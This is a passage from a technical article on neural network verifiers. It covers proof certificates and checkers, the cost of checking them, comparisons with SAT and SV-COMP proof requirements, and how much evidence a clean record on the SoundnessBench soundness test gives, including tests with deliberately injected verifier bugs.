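The comparison involves the verifiers as well as their checkers, so part of the gap may exist because NeuralSAT reached more verdicts in time than Marabou. Nguyen also leads NeuralSAT's development. Marabou's checker, unlike APTPchecker, doesn't use a commercial solver for its main work. A better measure of APTPchecker is the share of finished proofs that it certified, which ranged from 93.7% to 99.4% across two configurations each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN.

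The two verifiers divide the work with the checker differently. The table shows the best configuration of each.

| Verifier | Cases per proof, mean (median) | Undecided ReLUs per case, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 (36) | 601 (545) |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 (180) | 414 (179) |

α,β-CROWN writes longer certificates with easier cases. Gurobi still has a lot to do in both, because it may have to split on the undecided ReLUs itself. These certificates have far fewer leaves than Marabou's on the aircraft networks, partly because each leaf leaves more of the proof to the checker. Before optimisation, 17 of the proofs had more than 2,000 cases, and the largest had over 10,000.

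The verdict was "verified" for all 400 instances, so the trial shows how much computation checking takes but not how reliably the checker rejects false claims. The trial also left out the aircraft networks that Isac and colleagues used, because verifiers could solve those problems without splitting on ReLUs. APTPchecker didn't support residual networks, which Duong and colleagues call an engineering limitation rather than a fundamental one.

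### Abstraction, and other ways to reduce the cost

Some verifiers replace a network with a smaller one that is easier to analyse. For example, let

h(x) = 3 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.1), for x between −1 and 1

Because ReLU(x) is never larger than ReLU(x + 0.1), the simpler function g(x) = 3 − 2 ReLU(x + 0.1) is never larger than h. The lowest value of g is 0.8, so h is positive too. The verifier has to handle only one ReLU instead of two.

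A certificate for this argument has to show both that g is positive and that g never exceeds h. Without the second part, a verifier could replace the network with an unrelated one and produce a valid proof about that one instead. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2025) handles the two parts separately. Existing tools can certify the property of the smaller network, and the paper presents the first method for certifying the relationship between the networks. It describes the work as preliminary.

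Certificates can also contain a lot of unnecessary material. In later work on minimising proofs, Isac and colleagues removed facts that a verifier had learned but the proof didn't need, and their best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller. Smaller proofs take less storage, but the number of leaves still grows exponentially on harder problems.

Producing proofs may also make a verifier faster. Suppose a leaf assumes that ReLU A is active, B is inactive and C is active, but the contradiction doesn't use the constraints for B. Then A and C can't both be active, whether or not B is, so the verifier can skip the case where all three are active. Logic solvers have long used this technique, called clause learning. *PICID* (2025) applies it to neural network verification by reusing the multipliers from proofs. If this saves more time than recording the proofs takes, developers have a reason to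 produce certificates even if nobody checks them.

### What users still have to trust

With a certificate, we have to trust the checker instead of the verifier, which is an improvement if the checker is much simpler. Duong and colleagues put NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN at about 20,000 lines of code each and APTPchecker at 800. They also used CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a program, to test whether APTPchecker certifies a proof exactly when it has established every leaf. CrossHair explores paths only up to a limited depth, so this wasn't a complete proof.

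The 800 lines don't include Gurobi, which does most of the mathematics. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN also use Gurobi, so an error in it could make both a verifier and its checker wrong. Marabou's false verdicts in 2023 illustrate the risk, although they probably came from quadratic problems, which APTPchecker doesn't use. A wrong "infeasible" from Gurobi would still lead APTPchecker to accept a false case. Duong and colleagues suggest running several solvers as a safeguard.

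Marabou's multipliers avoid this dependence, since a checker can test them with simple arithmetic. But the original checker is a C++ program and can have bugs too, so researchers have rebuilt it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, where they can prove that the checker accepts only valid certificates.

A program also has to translate the network and the property into constraints. If the checker takes these constraints from the verifier, it may certify a correct proof about the wrong network. The average-pooling bug would have passed such a check, because the verifier would have supplied constraints with the wrong stride. APTP certificates contain no weights, and the checker reads the network from its original file. This protects against translation errors in the verifier, but not against errors in the checker's reader or in a reader that both programs use.

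Arithmetic is the remaining weak point. In the left leaf of the two-ReLU example, the contradiction is 1.2 ≤ 1.05, and the gap of 0.15 is too large to be an ordinary rounding error. If the gap were 10⁻¹⁷, rounding could make a consistent set of constraints look contradictory. A checker can avoid this by calculating with exact fractions, because every floating-point number is a fraction. Isac and colleagues also note that their checker never has to divide, which makes its calculations more stable. Even an exact check proves the property only for the idealised network that the constraints describe, and the deployed network may round differently.

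### What other contests require

SAT solvers, which decide whether some assignment satisfies a logical formula, gave "unsat" answers without proof long before neural network verifiers did. The SAT competitions later began requiring proofs of unsatisfiability, first in separate tracks and then in the main one.

The usual proof is a list of new clauses, each of which a checker can derive from earlier ones. Take these four clauses, which no assignment satisfies:

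(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y)

The proof first adds the clause "x". To verify this step, the checker supposes that x is false. The first clause then forces y to be true and the second forces y to be false, so x must be true. With x true, the third and fourth clauses force y to be both true and false, which completes the proof. DRAT, a common format for such proofs, also allows a more general kind of step. A later format, LRAT, adds hints about which earlier clauses to use, which makes checking faster and the checker simpler.

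The reasoning of a neural network verifier is harder to check than that of a SAT solver. SAT formulas contain only true-or-false variables, so there is no rounding, and a few simple rules can justify the reasoning of most solvers. Neural network verifiers handle many types of layer and combine several kinds of bounds with real-number calculations, which are subject to rounding.

SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, takes a different approach. Its tasks are programs with expected verdicts, so the organisers usually know the right answer before any tool runs. A tool that correctly reports a program as safe earns 2 points, and one that does so wrongly loses 32. If p is the chance that the claim is wrong, the expected score is

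2(1 − p) − 32p = 2 − 34p

In SV-COMP, claiming that a program is safe raises a tool's expected score only if the probability that the claim is false is below 1/17, or about 5.9%. VNN-COMP's break-even point is similar, at 6.25%, but in SV-COMP a false claim loses points even if no other tool can refute it.

SV-COMP tools also produce witnesses, which are records that help another program confirm a verdict. A witness for a bug describes how to reach it. A witness for a safe program lists facts that hold at certain points in the program, which a separate tool, called a validator, can use to try to reconstruct the proof. A tool can give the right verdict with an invalid witness, so knowing the expected verdict isn't enough to judge the witness. There are too many witnesses to check each by hand, so the organisers decide whether many of them are valid by a vote among validators. As with VNN-COMP's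 scoring in 2021, the vote can be wrong if several validators share an error. This matters less in SV-COMP, because the verdicts themselves don't depend on the vote.

### Why VNN-COMP doesn't require proofs yet

Ladner and colleagues want a proof requirement in the longer term. The main obstacle is that existing certificates cover only part of what the entrants do. For example, α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out impossible combinations of values, and it can split on curved functions as well as on ReLUs. A certificate would have to justify every cut and every such split. Certificates for tools that divide the input region need another kind of case, which APTP's published examples don't include.

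Vision transformers would need further rules. Their attention layers multiply two varying quantities, which is manageable. If u is at least a and v is at least b, then (u − a)(v − b) ≥ 0, which gives the linear bound

uv ≥ bu + av − ab

A checker could accept this as a standard rule, like Marabou's rules for ReLUs. Softmax is harder because it uses the exponential function. A computer can usually only approximate that function's values, so the checker would have to round every bound in the safe direction.

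The computing time needed to check certificates is hard to predict. In 2026 the organisers credited about 13,200 "verified" verdicts. Checking a certificate for each would take about 110 hours at an average of 30 seconds per certificate, or more than 3,600 hours at 1,000 seconds. Ladner and colleagues already describe the cost of running every submission on rented computers as high. They have published the evaluation platform so that teams can test their tools on their own machines, and teams could check their certificates on those machines too.

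Strictly requiring certificates would also change who can take part. SobolBox could not earn points for "unsat" verdicts based on sampling, nor could NNV or N2v for verdicts based only on a probabilistic guarantee. Teams with sound methods but no way to write certificates would lose points for their "unsat" verdicts too.

VNN-COMP could introduce certified verdicts in a separate track, as the SAT competitions did. The track could sensibly start with fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, because several verifiers can already produce certificates for them. It would not have tested the 77 verdicts that only ACT reached, because no certificate described here covers attention layers.

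## What does a clean record on a soundness test show?

A verifier can pass every instance with a planted counterexample and still be unsound, whereas a single "verified" verdict on such an instance proves that it is unsound, however small the network.

### The statistical bound

Suppose a verifier runs on all 206 planted instances in the original SoundnessBench without a false verification. Let e be its error rate, the probability that it returns "verified" on an instance with a hidden counterexample. If the instances are independent, the probability of a clean record is

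(1 − e)²⁰⁶

The probability of a clean record, (1 − e)^206, equals 5% when the error rate e is 1 − 0.05^(1/206), or about 1.4%. A verifier with a higher error rate would have a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 1.4% is the 95% upper bound on e. This bound doesn't apply to the share of "verified" verdicts that are false, because that share also depends on how many of a user's instances have counterexamples.

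The instances are not independent. They come from only 25 networks, because attacks found every planted counterexample on the 26th. A bug in the code for one type of layer can affect every instance on a network that has such a layer. For example, Zhou and colleagues' seven verifier configurations produced 60 false verifications, all in 11 of the 171 combinations of configuration and network. The verifiers failed on 60 of the 70 planted instances in those 11 combinations and on none of the 1,332 in the rest.

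Suppose a bug makes a verifier fail on every instance of 4% of networks and on no others. The verifier would have a clean record 0.02% of the time on 206 independent instances, but 36% of the time on 25 networks that each pass or fail as a whole.

| What counts as one trial | Trials | 95% upper bound after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | 206 | 1.4% |
| Network | 25 | 11.3% |
| Architecture | 9 | 28.3% |

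The second row is probably the fairest, although some bugs affect only part of a network's instances. Repeating the runs adds almost no evidence. When Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on a pooling network with five different random seeds, its false verifications were the same each time.

Even the higher bounds apply only to networks like those in the test. The benchmark exposed the pooling bug because its pooling layers happened to have a stride different from their kernel size. If the two had been equal, the same verifiers would have passed despite the bug. The library behind α,β-CROWN also supports recurrent networks, max pooling and trigonometric functions, none of which are in the original SoundnessBench.

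A clean record also depends on the type of property tested. Troxell and colleagues found a bug in which a verifier returned the result for the last wrong class it checked. A verifier with this bug could pass all 206 SoundnessBench instances, because the benchmark's networks have two classes and each instance has only one wrong class to rule out. The bug also required an optional setting that runs a mixed-integer solver before the main search.

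### Verifiers with deliberate bugs

A tester can measure a test's sensitivity directly by breaking a verifier on purpose and checking whether the test detects the fault. Zhou and colleagues did this with α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both set to split the input range, on four convolutional networks with 36 planted instances.

The first artificial bug shrinks the input region and the computed ranges inside the network. If a neuron's range is [l, u] and its value at the centre of the region is c, the faulty verifier uses

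[l + α(c − l), u + α(c − u)]

With α = 0.1, each end of the range moves a tenth of the way towards c. The second bug randomly drops a share β of the new branches in every round of branch and bound. For both bugs, the researchers searched for the smallest value that caused one false verification and the smallest value that made the verifier falsely verify every planted instance on a network. Each cell lists α,β-CROWN's value first and NeuralSAT's second.

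| Inputs, ε | Shrinkage: first false verdict | Shrinkage: all false | Dropped branches: first false verdict | Dropped branches: all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 0.2 | 28%, 27% | 62%, 33% | 39%, 40% | 43%, 42% |
| 75, 0.2 | 50%, 48% | 75%, 62% | 44%, 44% | 44%, 46% |
| 25, 0.5 | 27%, 26% | 55%, 31% | 38%, 39% | 40%, 41% |
| 75, 0.5 | 36%, 35% | 39%, 38% | 45%, 44% | 46%, 44% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is effective because it reveals both bugs once they are large enough, but the bugs have to be very large. A verifier that shrank a region with 25 inputs by 25% in every direction would have passed, even though it ignored all but 0.75²⁵ of the region's volume, or less than 0.1%.

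The planted points lie within 2% of the region's edge, so shrinking the region by more than 2% cuts them out. The verifier can then return a false "verified", but only if it proves the property on the remaining region, and it probably ran out of time before doing so.

The two-ReLU example shows how loose bounds can hide a bug. Suppose a bug shrinks only the input region, from [−1, 1] to [−(1 − α), 1 − α]. The lowest margin on the smaller region is

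1.2 − 1.5(1 − α)

This is positive once α exceeds 0.2, so a verifier with exact bounds would return a false "verified" from then on. Interval arithmetic without splitting gives the lower bound

1.2 − (1 − α) − 1.5(1 − α)

which is positive only once α exceeds 0.52. With α between 0.2 and 0.52, the second verifier has the same bug as the first but answers "unknown", so it passes the test.

Dropped branches go unnoticed for a similar reason. Suppose the verifier drops 5% of new branches, and it takes 30 splits to isolate the counterexample. The branch containing the counterexample survives all 30 with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the verifier usually loses it. But to return "verified", it must also settle all the other branches. Each split replaces one branch with two, of which 1.9 survive on average. Unless the bounds settle nearly half of these, the list of unsettled branches keeps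 growing until the verifier runs out of time.

If the bug drops a fraction β of branches, an average of 2(1 − β) survive each split. When β is above 50%, the list shrinks to nothing even if the bounds never settle a branch. The measured thresholds of 38% to 46% are close to that point. At 38%, the average is 1.24, and the bounds need to settle only about a fifth of the surviving branches to make the list shrink. The test therefore detected the bug only when the bug removed most of the branches that had to go for the list to shrink. This would also explain why the thresholds for the first false verdict and for all of them are so close together.

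Real bugs can be much easier to detect than these artificial ones. The pooling bug was consistent and made proofs easier, so the verifiers finished quickly with the wrong answer. By contrast, a bug that occasionally loses one branch is hard to detect, and planted instances would probably miss it. Davis and colleagues address this kind of error by proving that a splitting routine always covers the whole region.

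### A timeout is a missing test

PyRAT had a clean record on the 186 planted instances in the trial by Zhou and colleagues, but it reached no verdict on any of them, so a program that always printed "unknown" would have had the same record.

Timeouts also weaken the finding that no configuration falsely verified a claim on plain ReLU networks. The published averages imply that only 14 of the 959 runs on planted instances in those networks ended in a verdict. In all 14, the verifier found a counterexample.

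A timeout doesn't show what the verifier would have answered with more time. The benchmark's ordinary instances use the same networks, so they give a rough idea of how often a faulty verifier would have finished. A verifier whose only fault is missing the planted counterexamples should verify planted instances about as often as ordinary ones. Multiplying the number of planted instances by the fraction of ordinary instances verified therefore gives an estimate of the effective number of trials. The table gives this estimate for PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou, the only two configurations without a false verification.

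| Network type | Planted instances | PyRAT: ordinary instances verified | PyRAT: effective trials | Marabou 2024: ordinary instances verified | Marabou 2024: effective trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer | 36 | 25% | 9.0 | 45% | 16.2 |
| Two convolutional layers | 34 | 12.5% | 4.3 | 22.5% | 7.7 |
| Three convolutional layers | 36 | 12.5% | 4.5 | 20% | 7.2 |
| Fully connected, smaller | 18 | 45% | 8.1 | 45% | 8.1 |
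| Fully connected, larger | 13 | 15% | 2.0 | 15% | 2.0 |
| Average pooling | 20 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Tanh | 18 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 11 | 10% | 1.1 | 5% | 0.6 |
| Total | 186 | | about 29 | | about 42 |

If all 186 trials counted and were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.6%. With 29 effective trials it is 9.8%, and with 42 it is 6.9%. These bounds still treat instances that share a network as independent. On the pooling and tanh networks, where other configurations failed, neither tool verified any ordinary instances, so their clean records there are almost no evidence of soundness. The estimated number of effective trials is too low for bugs that make proofs easier, because a verifier with such a bug would finish more often.

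CORA's penalty-free record on SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition has the same weakness, because CORA reached no verdict beyond the 14 easy instances. Ladner and colleagues also leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance. Their SoundnessBench table lists seven of the thirteen tools, and it doesn't show which of the other six timed out on every instance and which never entered.

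### Small networks and published answers

SoundnessBench's images are only 5 by 5 pixels, or at most 75 numbers, while the object detector in the competition's YOLO benchmark takes 8,112 numbers as input. Some verifier errors may appear only with inputs that large, for example because rounding errors build up over longer sums.

A verifier may also run different code on small networks. According to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer programming method for smaller networks. If a test on small networks triggers that method, a clean record gives little evidence about the branch-and-bound code that handles large ones. A clean record on SoundnessBench also gives little evidence about the mismatch between ideal and deployed arithmetic that Szász and colleagues exploited, because the benchmark's networks contain no units designed to trigger it.

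Publishing the instances weakens later results in another way, because the bound of 1.4% assumes that the developers didn't use them to improve the tool. Now that auto_LiRPA's developers have fixed the pooling bug, a clean result on the same instances confirms the fix but gives much less evidence about undiscovered bugs. To find those, a tester needs new networks, preferably with other strides and kernel sizes.

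Developers can also tune a tool to a known test without meaning to hide anything. In VNN-COMP, each team chooses its own tool's parameters, and a tool may pass SoundnessBench with different settings from those it uses elsewhere. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition code separately and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the results. The tool's competition record therefore applies to a different version from the one ordinary users are asked to run. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include less tool tuning and more rigorous soundness evaluation.

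### The case for imperfect tests

Defenders of such tests can reply that the tests, like fuzzing, are meant to find bugs and shouldn't be expected to certify a verifier. Zhou and colleagues expect well-developed verifiers to pass most of the benchmark's instances, and recommend rerunning it after major changes to a tool or when the tool adds support for new settings.

This is a good defence, because the benchmark exposed the pooling bug, and that result doesn't depend on sample size, independence or realism. Objections about these apply only when someone cites a clean record as evidence of soundness.

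### What a soundness report should state

A clean record would be easier to judge if the report gave both the number of false verifications and the number of planted instances on which the verifier reached a verdict. The report should list timeouts and unsupported networks separately, as Troxell and colleagues do, and give the number of counterexamples the tool found with an attack before its proof procedure ran.

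A report should break these figures down by layer type and give the share of ordinary instances verified for each. PyRAT's entry for average pooling would then list 20 planted instances, no false verifications, no verdicts, and no ordinary instances verified. The breakdown should also include the tool's version and settings, details such as stride and the number of classes, and whether the tool's developers had seen the instances before.

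Finally, the report should include the smallest deliberate bug that the test detected in that verifier. Bugs modelled on real ones, such as a wrong stride or a result taken only from the last class, would be more informative than random damage. Inserting them requires the source code, which is closed for PyRAT, so its developers would have to run that part of the test themselves or give a tester access.
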